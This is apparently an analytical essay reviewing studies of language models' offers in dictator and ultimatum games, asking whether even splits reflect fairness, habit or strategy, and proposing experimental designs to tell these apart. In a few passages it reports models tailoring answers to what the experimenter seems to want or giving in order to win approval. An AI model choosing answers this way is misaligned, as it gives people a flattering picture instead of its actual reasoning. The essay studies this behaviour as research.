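| Sonnet 4.5 | 41.0 | 36.7 | −4.3 | −11.5 | −10.0 | 20.0 | −5.0 | −15.0 |
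| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.8 | 1.5 | −5.3 | 0.4 | −13.1 | −11.4 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| GPT-4o | 46.2 | 34.7 | −11.5 | −12.8 | −10.6 | −5.4 | −18.7 | −9.9 |
| GPT-4 | 48.8 | 22.5 | −26.3 | −32.3 | −30.1 | −17.6 | −22.3 | −29.2 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 34.6 | 5.1 | −29.5 | −20.4 | −46.5 | −11.9 | −44.3 | −24.5 |

One column heading in the paper's summary table is reversed, so the table contradicts these figures. The heading is "DG allocation > UG Offer?", but the entry is "Yes" for the five models that offered more in the ultimatum game.

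Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro have almost the same average gap, and both gaps would be normal for a group of people. But Opus gave only 3 percent as a dictator, so its strategic share is 82 percent, far above that of any human group in the earlier table. Gemini 2.5 Pro's strategic share is 40 percent, and both of its offers are close to typical human averages.

The division into five strategic and five unstrategic models does not hold at every stake. Polachek and colleagues mention that GPT-3.5 offered less in the ultimatum game at 200,000 rupees. They do not mention the opposite exception, which is that Sonnet 4.5 gave 20 percent as a dictator but offered 40 percent in the ultimatum game at 2,000 rupees. Only GPT-5.1 had a larger gap at that stake. If the researchers had tested only 2,000 rupees, they would have counted Sonnet among the strategic models.

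### A small gap from a model that gives almost nothing

DeepSeek-R1's average gap is under 4 points, one of the two smallest in the table. As a dictator it gave nothing in almost every answer, and its most common ultimatum offer was one rupee, whatever the stake. Nearly all of the little it offered depended on the veto, so its strategic share is 99 percent.

R1's reasoning is also the easiest to examine, because the model writes it out before answering. Polachek and colleagues print two examples, both from the ultimatum game with 20 rupees at stake and 493 rupees in savings. In the first, R1 writes that a purely rational responder should accept 1 rupee, but that after an offer of 1 or 2 rupees "the responder might feel insulted and reject it". It adds that proposers in published experiments often offer 30 to 40 percent and that responders often reject less than 20 percent. It then considers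 amounts between 3 and 8 rupees and chooses 5.

One would expect this reasoning from a strategic proposer. R1 states the rule correctly, estimates the risk of rejection and looks for an offer that is probably safe. The estimate comes largely from training text about how people play this game.

In the second example, R1 also settles on 5 rupees, but its reasoning first goes back and forth between 1, 5, 8 and 10, mostly over what kind of answer the researchers want. The instructions favour 1 rupee, but R1 is also asked to respond like a human, which suggests offering more. It considers the possibility that "the user wants the game theory answer". An offer chosen this way is partly a guess about what the experimenter wants, which has little to do with fairness or the responder's veto.

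Neither example is typical. R1's average offer at this stake was 6.3 percent, or about 1.3 rupees, so at most a quarter of its offers could have been 5 rupees or more. Offering 1 rupee can make sense for a proposer who wants only money and knows that offers can be rejected. If accepted, it leaves the proposer 19 rupees, compared with 15 for an offer of 5. If the responder is certain to accept 5, offering 1 earns more on average only when its chance of acceptance is above 15/19, or about 79 percent. R1 may have estimated a chance that high from the statement that a sensible responder takes any positive amount, or it may have simply followed the recommendation.

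### One model, five stakes

GPT-5.1's average gap of 11 points is a poor summary of its behaviour. The next table shows its offers in percent and its gap in percentage points. The last column shows the gap for the Czech students whom Novakova and Flegr asked about the same five numbers, in crowns instead of rupees.

| Stake | Dictator offer | Ultimatum offer | GPT-5.1's gap | Czech students' gap |
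|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 45.7 | 49.7 | 4.0 | 17.5 |
| 200 | 38.5 | 44.3 | 5.8 | 15.5 |
| 2,000 | 12.7 | 42.6 | 29.9 | 15.3 |
| 20,000 | 26.7 | 41.8 | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| 200,000 | 46.8 | 48.2 | 1.4 | 13.9 |

At 200,000 rupees, GPT-5.1 gave nearly half in both games, and the difference between them is small enough to be chance. A test at that stake alone might suggest that the model is intrinsically fair, but at 2,000 rupees, 70 percent of its ultimatum offer depended on the veto, which would suggest that its fairness is mostly strategic. Its ultimatum offers stayed between 42 and 50 percent throughout, so the change comes almost entirely from the dictator game.

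Changing the stakes has much less effect on people. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) combined 31 studies with 3,233 participants who played for real money. Larger stakes had almost no effect on ultimatum offers (0.02 standard deviations) and lowered dictator offers slightly (0.14 standard deviations).

The human gap should therefore widen a little as stakes rise. In Carpenter et al. (2005), the gap grew from 12 points at $10 to 16 at $100, though each group had only about 20 proposers. It narrowed slightly among the Czech students. Neither study found anything like a rise from 6 to 30 points followed by a fall to 1.

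Sonnet 4.5's dictator offers followed a pattern similar to GPT-5.1's. In every answer, Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly half at 20, 200 and 200,000 rupees and exactly 20 percent at 2,000. At 20,000, it gave 35 percent on average. No obvious economic reason explains why two models from different companies were least generous at 2,000 rupees. Polachek and colleagues suggest that several of the models lack a strong sense of how the size of a stake should influence a decision. But the choices need not be random. Araujo and Uhlig found that models' choices in the ultimatum game differed widely but were predictable from the size of the stake and whether the players were human or AI.

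Sonnet gave the same answer all 300 times, so the statistical margin of error is zero, yet its offer drops by 30 points when the stake is ten times larger. The error bars measure only how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same, so they don't show how well the result would hold up under a slightly different prompt.

Gemini 1.5 Pro is the only model that, like the villagers, offered a steadily smaller percentage in the ultimatum game as the stakes rose. Polachek and colleagues take this as a sign that it can factor the value of the stakes into its decisions. A simpler explanation is that it always offers a token amount, which is a smaller percentage of a larger sum. Its average offers were about 1 rupee out of 20, 3 out of 200, 6 out of 2,000 and 20 out of 20,000.

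### Do models with a negative gap fail to tell the games apart?

Polachek and colleagues conclude that the five models with no positive gap don't understand the strategic side of the ultimatum game and fail to distinguish a game with retaliation from one without. The first conclusion is plausible for some of the models, but the second doesn't fit the numbers. A model that couldn't tell the games apart would make about the same offer in both. At 200 rupees, Kimi K1.5 offered 47 percent as a dictator and half a percent in the ultimatum game, the largest difference for any model at any stake.

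Kimi therefore responded very strongly to something in the prompts, but in the opposite direction from a strategic player, who would normally have no reason to offer less when the recipient can reject the offer. GPT-4's drop from 49 to 22 percent is just as hard to explain by strategy.

These models may have treated the dictator game as a question about kindness and the ultimatum game as a problem in game theory. Schmidt and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for the negative gap in GPT-3.5's advice. Kimi's answers fit this reading well, since all 300 of its ultimatum offers at 20 rupees were exactly 1 rupee, the textbook solution. Polachek and colleagues also think the more generous models fall back on socially approved answers from their training data. If so, the textbook solution to the ultimatum game is in those data too, and a model could give either kind of answer depending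 on which game it recognises.

A positive gap doesn't prove understanding either. GPT-3.5's ultimatum offers jumped from 9 percent at 20 rupees to 39 percent at 200 and were back at 10 percent at 200,000. No obvious belief about responders would produce those offers. Polachek and colleagues predict only that a strategic proposer who wants money will offer *at least* as much in the ultimatum game as in the dictator game, so by their standard a gap of zero isn't necessarily a mistake.

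### What else differed between the prompts

Polachek and colleagues tried to change as little as possible when they adapted the villagers' instructions for the dictator game, but the two prompts differ in more than the veto. Both include advice to make the lowest possible offer. In the dictator prompt, this advice is unconditional, since a dictator who wants money should give the minimum. In the ultimatum prompt, it applies only if the responder wants as much money as possible and will therefore accept any positive offer.

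This difference could widen or narrow the gap. A model that favors its own payoff but does not predict such rational responders has a reason to follow the advice as a dictator and ignore it in the ultimatum game, which would widen the gap. Another model might treat the longer explanation in the ultimatum prompt as evidence that responders accept any offer. It would then discount the veto described in the same prompt, so a small gap could mean only that the model accepted the explanation.

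The opening lines also differ. In the dictator game, the model reads that its own earnings and the receiver's will depend on its decision. In the ultimatum game, it reads that its own earnings will depend on both players' decisions, without any mention of the responder's earnings. The dictator wording may draw more attention to the other person, which would raise dictator offers and shrink the gap between the two games' offers.

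When Polachek and colleagues told GPT-4 and Kimi that they had 493 rupees in savings, GPT-4 offered about 13 points less in the ultimatum game and Kimi about 8 points less. The villagers' offers, by contrast, did not depend significantly on whether they had earned money beforehand.

All the prompts also begin by telling the model to respond as if it were human, so the offers may show how a model thinks a person would play rather than how it would play itself. In a second version of the ultimatum game, Polachek and colleagues repeated this instruction just before asking for the amount. They estimate that the repetition raised Kimi's offers by about 30 points, Opus's by 21 and GPT-4's by 15, but it had no clear effect on GPT-5.1. Sonnet 4.5's offers fell by about 7 points, to exactly 30 percent in all 1,500 answers.

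The request was not repeated in the dictator game, so the gaps with matching prompts are unknown. If the request had left the dictator offers unchanged, Kimi's gap of −30 points would have nearly disappeared, and Opus's would have more than doubled to about 36 points.

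## Does a small gap show fairness or blindness to the threat?

GPT-5.1 offered about 50 percent in both games at the largest stake in the ten-model test, so its gap was close to zero. A model with this result may be intrinsically fair and share even without the threat of rejection, or it may be insensitive to the threat and offer half whatever the rules are.

The dictator game provides the best argument for fairness. A dictator can keep all the money without penalty, so one who gives away half must have a reason other than fear, and a wish to divide fairly is the obvious one. The same wish explains the ultimatum offer, because the threat of rejection doesn't change what a proposer offers if they already want to give half.

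A model that makes the same offer in both games may be insensitive to the veto. In the ultimatum game, the proposer's payoff depends on whether the responder accepts, but the model's offer doesn't reflect this. Equal offers alone don't show fairness, since a program that printed "50" whenever a prompt mentioned dividing $100 would make them too.

The offers can't favour either explanation, because both predict them equally well. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

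*odds after the test = odds before the test × P(offers | fair) ÷ P(offers | insensitive)*

P(offers | fair) is the probability that a fair model offers a near-equal split in both games, and P(offers | insensitive) is the same probability for a model that gives half out of fixed habit. If both are about 0.95, the offers barely change the odds between these two explanations. They are still strong evidence against a third, that the model is selfish and shares only to avoid rejection.

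The two explanations can also both be true, because fairness concerns why a model offers 50 and insensitivity concerns whether the veto affects the choice. A model can favour equal divisions and never consider the risk of rejection. It can also be neither fair nor insensitive, if it picks 50 out of habit and keeps it after checking that a responder would accept it.

### An equal split or a round number

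Half of $100 is an equal division, but it is also a round number and the middle of the range. Researchers can separate these by changing what a gift is worth. Suppose the dictator has $100 and the recipient gets *m* dollars for every dollar the dictator gives. A gift of *x* leaves the two players equal when

100 − *x* = *m* × *x*

which gives *x* = 100/(1 + *m*).

| Value of each $1 to the recipient | Gift that makes the players equal | Gift from a habit of answering 50 |
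|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | $80 | $50 |
| $1 | $50 | $50 |
| $4 | $20 | $50 |

The two can be told apart in every row except the middle one, which is the ordinary game. An altruist who wants the gift to do a lot of good would tend to give more when each dollar is worth more, while someone who wants equality would give less.

Dodivers and Rafai (2025), in *Uncovering the fairness of AI*, varied the multiplier in this way for two OpenAI models. They concluded that ChatGPT-3.5's habit of giving half, which Brookins and DeBacker had read as fairness, reflected a focal point, meaning an answer that stands out from the alternatives. GPT-4o's choices fitted altruism better than a dislike of inequality. GPT-4o gives half more reliably than almost any other model, so this result casts some doubt on the usual reading of an even split as fairness. Its even splits seem to reflect more than a focal point,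 but they may not express a preference for equality.

Rewording the prompt is another way to test for a favourite number. Einwiller and colleagues, in *Benevolent Dictators?*, wrote ten neutral versions of the dictator prompt and ran each one ten times on eight models. They also varied the amount, the unit and the system prompt. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku stayed very close to an equal split, even when dividing litres of water, kilograms of rice or an amount with 20 decimal places. Half of an amount with that many decimals is not a round number, so these two models were not just repeating "50" or "5". They could still be halving whatever a prompt asks them to divide out of habit.

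Other models were much less stable. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed its offer sharply after small changes in wording, and gave much more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". A preference for equality wouldn't depend on how a prompt abbreviates a currency. Gemini 2.0 Flash also became more generous as the amount grew, whereas people tend to become less generous. When models didn't give half, they usually gave more than half, which a preference for equality doesn't explain either.

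### Misread rules and remembered experiments

A model may fail to raise its offer in the ultimatum game because it misinterprets the veto. GPT-3.5, for example, wrote that a rejected proposer keeps the money. Such a mistake does not explain why the dictator offer is already half, and it is a weaker explanation for models such as DeepSeek-R1, whose written reasoning gives the rules correctly.

A model can also respond to a threat that doesn't exist. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on a version of the dictator game in which the recipient can refuse the offer, but the dictator then keeps the entire sum. The chance of acceptance therefore shouldn't matter to the dictator. Yet Microsoft's Phi 4 justified giving 40 percent by writing that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted". If this is why it gave 40 percent, its dictator offer is partly strategic.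 The gap between its dictator and ultimatum offers could then be close to zero because the model raises both offers to avoid rejection, rather than because it is fair or insensitive to the threat.

This version's wording makes the mistake more likely because it mentions accepting or refusing, which an ordinary dictator prompt doesn't. A model's written justification also may not describe what produced its offer.

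Phi 4's answer sounds like a summary of published ultimatum experiments, and Cook and colleagues found references to such experiments in several models' explanations. To make the game harder to recognise, they rewrote it as a problem about a currency trader who may offer a buyer a discount. The payoffs were the same, but offers from Meta's two Llama 4 models fell to zero. Some models' written reasoning suggests that the disguise worked at least partly by keeping them from drawing on the research literature.

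Explaining the 50 by recall has two problems. First, a model that copied the human dictator literature should give well under half. It would have to take the number from ultimatum experiments, where the equal split is the most common offer. Second, the currency version removes most of the reasons to be fair. Few people would feel obliged to share a trading position with an institutional buyer, so even a sincerely fair agent might offer nothing.

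### Politeness and imaginary money

Developers train chat models on human judgments of their answers, and few judges would object to an equal split. Einwiller and colleagues list the models' use of fairness as a safe answer among the possible causes of their results. They also found that a long system prompt from DeepSeek's chatbot made four of the eight models markedly more generous, so instructions unrelated to the game can change the offer.

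If a model gives in order to please the person it is talking to, it should give most when that person is the recipient. The evidence on this is mixed. Cook and colleagues used first-person prompts, in which the user was the other player, and prompts that described a game between two other people and asked the model to act as one of them. Mistral Small 3.1 gave about 16 percent to the user and about 44 percent to the other player in the described game. Phi 4 gave more to the user, about 54 percent compared with about 45.

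The model is also dividing money that it will never receive, so it loses nothing by giving some away. Brañas-Garza and colleagues found that people who play for hypothetical money also cluster more tightly around the equal split. Johnson and Obradovich (2023), in *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism*, tried to give models a real stake by promising to buy tokens, the units in which OpenAI charges for its models, and use them to run the model that was making the choice.

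The first task involved nobody but the model. Under one version of the prompt, a certain number of tokens would be bought if the model wrote "0", but it could refuse some of them. The most capable of the four models, text-davinci-003, kept every token in 98 percent of these trials. The dictator prompt was almost identical, except that the model could share the tokens instead of refusing them. Writing "0" would again have kept everything, but only 6 percent of text-davinci-003's answers gave away less than 1 percent of the tokens, and its median gift was 29.8 percent.

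This comparison shows what the model does when there is nobody to share with. Without it, a gift could just mean that the model doesn't try to get the larger amount. The other three models took the maximum in fewer than a fifth of their valid answers in this check, so their dictator offers are hard to interpret.

Text-davinci-003 also gave less to the experimenter (22 percent) than to other AI models (32 to 36 percent), which counts against a simple wish to please the person asking. However, the model had only a sentence in the prompt as evidence that the stake was real. It couldn't check whether anyone bought the tokens, and it probably wouldn't benefit from being used more. The 2025 journal version has a more cautious title that refers to "completions that simulate altruism". Since this model typically gave about 30 percent, the experiment doesn't show that a model would give half when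 something is at stake.

### Giving after reasoning

If half is a quick default, a model should offer it less often when it reasons before answering. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models that do and don't reason first, from four developers, in 100 trials of the dictator game for each. The table gives the average offers in percent and the change in percentage points.

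| Models compared | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 49.6 | 42.0 | −7.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 47.3 | 29.7 | −17.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 48.8 | 27.6 | −21.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 41.0 | 32.1 | −8.9 |

Offers fell in every pair, which supports the idea that part of the near-equal split is a default. But the pattern differed between models. O1 gave nothing in 16 percent of its answers, and its average and spread are what we would expect if it gave exactly half in the rest. So with reasoning, o1 usually still split equally but occasionally gave nothing. R1's answers were tightly grouped around 28 percent, which is also the human average.

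Most of these pairs are different models, so differences in training could also explain the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the cleanest comparison because it is one model with reasoning switched on or off. Cook and colleagues' results for Phi 4 suggest that the effect also depends on the prompt. In the first-person version, Phi 4 gave about 54 percent and its two reasoning variants gave about 35 percent. When the prompt described the game from outside and asked the model to act as a player, all three gave about 45 percent.

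Reasoning also may not reveal what a model already preferred. Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o play a public goods game, in which players can contribute to a fund that is doubled and split equally among everyone. GPT-4o contributed in 96 percent of trials when it answered directly and in 33 percent when it first worked through 15 steps. It wrote the steps itself, and one of its shorter lists ended with a step about ensuring self-interest, so the reasoning may have added a selfish goal that was not in the prompt.

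In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found something similar in choices between gambles and certain payments. When not told what to aim for, reasoning models maximised their expected gain by default. A reasoning model that gives less as a dictator may therefore be treating the game as a maximisation exercise, and a model that gives half may be treating it as a question about good manners.

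Li and Shirado tested models only as responders in the ultimatum game, so their study doesn't show whether reasoning widens the gap between dictator and ultimatum offers. One would expect it to if the reasoning includes the risk of rejection, because when a model prefers to give less, it again has to offer more than it prefers to avoid being rejected.

### Features inside Llama

Zhang and colleagues looked inside Llama-3.1-8B for what determines its dictator offer, which was 46.4 percent with a neutral prompt. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into many features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They selected the 2,048 features that best distinguished the activity under a "generous" prompt from that under a "selfish" one, then tested whether these features affect the offer or only correlate with it.

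The researchers gave the model the generous prompt but replaced the activity of some features with the values recorded under the selfish prompt. Doing this for 328 features that are relatively active in multi-step reasoning tasks lowered the average gift by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points for an equally large random set of the remaining candidates. Replacing the activity of features linked to emotion words had little effect, which is some evidence against the idea that the model gives because of a generally warm tone.

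Zhang and colleagues built a steering vector from such features, and it changes the offers in both games. This is good evidence that the model doesn't produce the two offers by entirely separate processes, such as recalling a memorised answer for each game.

The evidence that the shared cause is fairness is weaker. The researchers labelled each feature by the words it makes more likely, and their list of fairness words includes "equal" and "fair" but also "middle" and "50". One of their example features promotes "intermediate" and "middle", and another promotes "split" and "50". These features could represent a preference for equality or just a tendency to choose the middle of a range.

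The model's behaviour as a responder has the same ambiguity. Steering it in the generous direction raised the smallest offer it would accept. A more generous responder should accept less, so the vector doesn't simply represent generosity. Either a preference for equal shares or a pull towards the number 50 would explain the result.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether the vector changes numerical answers in general. It had almost no effect on three reasoning puzzles, but none of these asked the model to divide a total, so they might not have revealed a pull towards the middle. Tasks in which the model divided $100 between a safe and a risky investment are a better test, but the researchers show those results only in a chart.

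The shared features also don't reveal whether the model ignores the veto. Suppose a model would give 45 percent in the dictator game, and a push in the selfish direction lowers that to 10 percent. Its ultimatum offer would also fall from 45 to 10 percent if it ignores the veto, but only to 40 percent if it accounts for the veto and treats 40 percent as the safe offer. Offers fall in both games either way, so only the size of the fall in the ultimatum game would distinguish the two cases, and Zhang and colleagues don't state it.

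### What "intrinsic" can mean for a model

A person is intrinsically fair if they care about a fair division for its own sake. Cook and colleagues say that language models don't want anything, so applying the term to a model requires an observable substitute for caring. A reasonable one is that the model stays fair when the prompt is reworded, when fairness works against whatever goal it has, and when nothing enforces fairness.

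A fair model should follow a stable principle, even if the amount it gives changes. If each dollar is worth $4 to the recipient, a model that wants equal payoffs has to give $20 out of $100. A model that gives $50 regardless is more stable but less fair. Some wording changes also change what is fair. Llama 4 Scout gave about 45 percent as a player but recommended giving about 1 percent as an adviser, and an adviser arguably owes something to the client. Neutral rewordings like those of Einwiller and colleagues are a better test because they don't change what is fair.

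People's offers may also change with how the game is described. *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence* describes a meta-analysis that collected the instructions from human dictator experiments to test whether their wording predicts how much people give. Requiring a model to make the same offer under every description would be unreasonable, since people probably don't.

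It is hard to tell whether a chat model sacrifices anything by giving in a dictator game, because it usually has no goal that the gift could harm. Johnson and Obradovich tried to supply such a goal with tokens, and an instruction can also supply one. When Zhang and colleagues told Llama it was a selfish decision maker, it still gave 22.1 percent. This could mean that Llama acts fairly even when instructed otherwise, or that a small model failed to follow the instruction properly.

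A gap of zero seems to show that a model's fairness doesn't depend on enforcement, but a model that ignores the responder's veto will also have a gap of zero. The same problem affects the Claude models that kept cooperating in Affonso's final rounds. A zero gap is informative only if the model has shown that it responds to enforcement when its preferred offer might be rejected. A positive gap doesn't rule out intrinsic fairness, since the proposer may still give most of the offer without the threat of a veto.

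A model's fairness can be real even if it was trained. People also learn to share, often from parents who praised them for it, and we don't usually call their fairness fake for that reason. To judge the model's fairness, we need to know whether it now shares to be fair or to win approval. If it divides equally only when the user seems likely to approve, it is seeking approval, however it learned to share.

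One can also argue that only behaviour matters. Economists in the revealed-preference tradition infer what people value from their choices, provided those choices are consistent, and Cook and colleagues apply this approach to models. On this view, a model that divides evenly wherever a fair person would is fair, whether the cause is concern for the recipient or a pattern in the training data. This position is sensible for many purposes, because the recipient gets the same $50 in either case and we cannot directly observe other people's motives either.

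A behavioural definition of fairness requires more than two matching offers. Tak and colleagues tested models for basic consistency, such as whether a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Models without reasoning often failed, and the researchers call the use of such models in economic games "fundamentally ungrounded". Many of the models that most reliably give half, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, do not use reasoning. Cook and colleagues are more optimistic, because the offers in their dictator game barely changed with the size of the pot.

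The behavioural view also distinguishes fairness from insensitivity to the veto. A model that ignores the veto will keep offering half even when it has good evidence that the responder would reject half, while a model that considers the veto has a reason to offer more. If two models made the same choices in every such situation, the behavioural view would give no reason to call one fair and the other blind.

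## Which further tests can tell the two readings apart?

A fair proposer and one that always answers "half" behave identically as long as the responder is sure to accept half. An experimenter must make the responder demand more than the model would give anyway to test whether the model takes the veto into account. Testing whether the model is fair requires removing the threat of rejection and everything in the prompt that hints at one.

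### Three agents in four conditions

Suppose a model divides $100 in a dictator game, an ordinary ultimatum game and two altered ultimatum games. The prompt states in one altered game that the responder will accept any offer, and in the other that the responder will reject any offer below 60 percent. The table shows the percentage that three kinds of agent would offer in each game.

| Condition | Fair and attentive | Selfish strategist | Always halves |
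|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Ordinary ultimatum game | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Responder accepts anything | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Responder rejects below 60 percent | 60 | 60 | 50 |

The fair agent and the one that always halves differ only in the last row. The fair agent would prefer an equal split, but it raises its offer to $60 because keeping $40 is better than keeping nothing. The agent that always halves offers $50 and gets nothing. The selfish strategist also offers $60, so the experimenter needs the dictator game as well to distinguish it from the fair agent.

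If the prompt says that the responder will accept any offer, the proposer faces no more risk of rejection than a dictator does, but the prompt still describes an ultimatum game. A model that gives nothing as a dictator but offers this responder 40 percent has probably recognised the ultimatum game and given its usual answer, without using what the prompt says about the responder.

The experimenter also has to make the 60 percent demand believable. One way is to tell the model that the responder has already written down the smallest offer they will accept, as Kahneman and colleagues' students did. A computer program could apply the same rule, but a model's offers to a program may not reflect any concern for fairness.

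A model might also offer 60 percent just because the prompt contains that number. To check, the experimenter can run a dictator game in which the recipient has written down 60 percent as the least they would like but can't reject the offer. A selfish strategist would give nothing, while a model that copies the number would give 60 percent.

### An agent that refuses the demand

An agent can understand the 60 percent demand and still offer 50 percent, because it would rather leave with nothing than give in to an unfair demand. Its offers then match those of an agent that always splits evenly.

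Fehr and Schmidt's model shows when a proposer would do this. A proposer who meets a demand of *t*, where *t* is more than half, keeps 1 − *t* and ends up 2*t* − 1 behind the responder. The proposer's utility is

(1 − *t*) − α(2*t* − 1)

where α is the cost of each unit by which the other player is ahead. A rejection gives zero, so the proposer refuses the demand if α is greater than (1 − *t*)/(2*t* − 1). This limit is 2 for a demand of 60 percent, 4.5 for 55 percent and 24.5 for 51 percent. In the distribution that Fehr and Schmidt assumed, one person in ten has an α of 4. Such a person would refuse to keep only 40 percent but would agree to keep 45.

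Comprehension questions can help show whether a model that offers $50 has misread the rules. The experimenter describes the same game in a separate conversation, so that the questions can't influence the offer, and asks what each player would receive after an offer of $50 and which offer would earn the proposer the most. If the model answers that each player would receive $50, it has misread the rules. If it answers that both would receive nothing and that offering $60 would earn the most, but still offers $50 when it plays, it is knowingly giving up money.

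Correct answers don't prove that the model refuses on principle, because it may know the rule and fail to use it when choosing an amount. To check further, the experimenter can lower the demand to 51 percent, where refusing means giving up $49 to avoid being $2 behind. The experimenter can also make the model the responder. An agent that refuses on principle to give away $60 and keep $40 should also reject an offer of $40. GPT-4o told Wang and colleagues that it would accept $1, so if it offered half despite a 60 percent demand, it would be unlikely to be acting on principle.

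### Weakening the veto by degrees

*Expectations and Fairness in a Modified Ultimatum Game* (Suleiman, 1996) introduced a version of the game in which a rejection multiplies both players' shares by a factor called delta, between 0 and 1. If delta is 0, a rejection destroys all the money, as in an ordinary ultimatum game. If delta is 0.9, a rejection reduces each player's share by only a tenth. If delta is 1, a rejection changes nothing, so the proposer is in effect a dictator.

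Suleiman found that both players' actions and beliefs changed systematically with delta. For players who care only about money, the standard solution is the same at every delta below 1, because the responder still earns more by accepting any positive offer than by rejecting it.

The choice model shows how a selfish proposer should respond. With *d* for delta, an offer of *x* earns this proposer on average

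(1 − *x*) × [*p*(*x*) + *d*(1 − *p*(*x*))]

Suppose the proposer again believes that the chance of acceptance rises linearly from zero at an offer of nothing to certainty at an offer of 40 percent. The best offer is then 40 percent for any delta up to one third, 30 percent at 0.5, 20 percent at 0.6 and zero when delta is above about 0.71. The calculation can reasonably keep this belief the same at every delta under Fehr and Schmidt's model, because a rejection shrinks the money and the inequality in the same proportion, so the responder's smallest acceptable offer doesn't change.

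Van Dijk, De Cremer and Handgraaf (2004), in *Social value orientations and the strategic use of fairness in ultimatum bargaining*, used the delta game to find out whose fairness is strategic. They gave students at Leiden University nine hypothetical choices, such as whether to take 500 points each or 560 for themselves and 300 for another person. They classified 89 students, who mostly chose equal and jointly high payoffs, as "prosocial" and 71 as "proself". Each student then divided 100 chips, with delta at either 0 or 0.9.

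In the ordinary ultimatum game, the two groups made similar offers, averaging 48.4 chips for prosocial students and 45.8 for proself students. With the weak veto, prosocial students offered 44.8 on average and proself students only 31.7. The proself students offered less even though they thought acceptance was less likely, rating its likelihood at 3.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.8 in the ordinary game. They seem to have offered less because a rejection would hardly hurt them.

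*Less power or powerless?* (2008) reports that proposers offered less as the responder's power shrank, but more again when the responder had none, apparently because they then felt responsible for the other person. If so, the gap between dictator and ultimatum offers underestimates how strategic people are, and a delta of 0.9 may reveal more than a dictator game. Tests of a model should therefore include several values of delta.

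The delta game can identify a selfish strategist, but it can't distinguish a fair agent from one that always splits evenly. Both would offer 50 percent at every delta, because neither has a reason to change its offer when the veto is weaker.

### Tokens that are worth more to one player

In Kagel, Kim and Moser's *Fairness in Ultimatum Games with Asymmetric Information and Asymmetric Payoffs* (1996), players bargained over chips that could be worth different amounts of money to each of them, and the experiment varied who knew the exchange rates. If a chip is worth twice as much to the proposer as to the responder, a proposer who halves out of habit offers 50 chips out of 100, while one who wants equal earnings offers about 67. The multiplied gifts in Dodivers and Rafai's dictator game create a similar difference between halving and equalizing earnings.

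Unequal chip values also let people choose the definition of fairness that suits them, and Kagel and colleagues concluded that offers generally reflected a self-serving one. Responders were more likely to reject an unequal division of the money if the proposer had made it knowingly. A model that offers equal chips when they are worth more to it may be fair by one standard, may be choosing the standard that pays it more, or may just be halving the chips. The experimenter can test this by reversing the exchange rate. If the chips are worth twice as much to the responder, equal money requires an offer of only 33 chips, and a self-serving proposer will switch to splitting the money equally.

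Hiding the exchange rate from the responder weakens the threat of rejection, though the responder can still veto the offer. Van Dijk and colleagues tested this in a separate experiment with students at Maastricht University, in which chips were worth twice as much to the proposer as to the responder. When the responder knew this, prosocial students offered an average of 59.1 chips and proself students 57.9. When the responder didn't know, prosocial students offered 55.6 and proself students 43.5. Even an offer of 59.1 chips gave the responder only 42 percent of the money, so the prosocial students only partly made up for the exchange rate.

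People also exploit hidden information in a market setting. Huang, Kessler and Niederle (2025), in *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed*, had 374 people act as buyers and sellers. Each buyer offered a price that the seller could accept or refuse, and refusal left both with nothing. When sellers didn't know how much the good was worth to the buyer, buyers with a high value made lower offers, as if they had a low value. They said they expected uninformed sellers to accept these offers, and the sellers did.

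A similar test would be easy to run on a language model. The prompt would give the exchange rate and say whether the responder knows it. An agent that cares about equal money would make the same offer either way, while a strategist would offer less when the responder can't recognise an unfair split.

### What researchers have tried with language models

No published study seems to have tested language models on the delta game or against a responder known to demand more than half. The closest test to the one with unequal tokens is a dictator prompt from Zhang and colleagues, in which the other player receives $4 for every $1 the model gives up but cannot reject the offer.

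*GLEE* (2024), a benchmark of economic games played in language, includes a bargaining game in which two players take turns making offers and each player's future earnings shrink by a discount factor as time passes. A rejection therefore reduces what both players can earn, as in the delta game, but it also lets the responder make the next offer. A model that raises its offer may be responding to the loss from delay or to the risk of a tough counteroffer.

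*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) studied a different kind of game, in which payoffs depended on a price set by the players' combined actions. The two agents still behaved alike when one valued the good only slightly more than the other, but they switched abruptly to choices close to the selfish best response when the difference was large. If models react to a veto in the same way, a model that ignores a 51 percent demand might still respond to a demand of 60 or 70 percent, so experimenters should test more than one size of demand.

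### Six models as proposers and responders

Araujo and Uhlig tested six models in the ultimatum game at stakes of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. The models played for themselves or advised a human, against a human or another AI. The table gives each model's average offer and the smallest share it would accept as a responder, both in percent. The last column shows how many percentage points more the model offered to a human responder than to an AI.

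| Model | Average offer | Smallest acceptable share | Extra for a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5 | 0.2 | 6.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2 | 11.8 | −23.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 33.1 | 16.5 | 27.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1 | 10.0 | −1.8 (not significant) |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3 | 46.7 | 6.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9 | 36.3 | 12.9 |

Offers varied widely between situations, which the averages don't show. Llama 3.3 gave away about 92 percent when it played for itself against another AI at the lowest stake, but recommended giving about 20 percent when it advised a human. As the stakes rose, four of the models offered a smaller share, Gemma offered a larger one, and GPT-5 mini's share barely changed.

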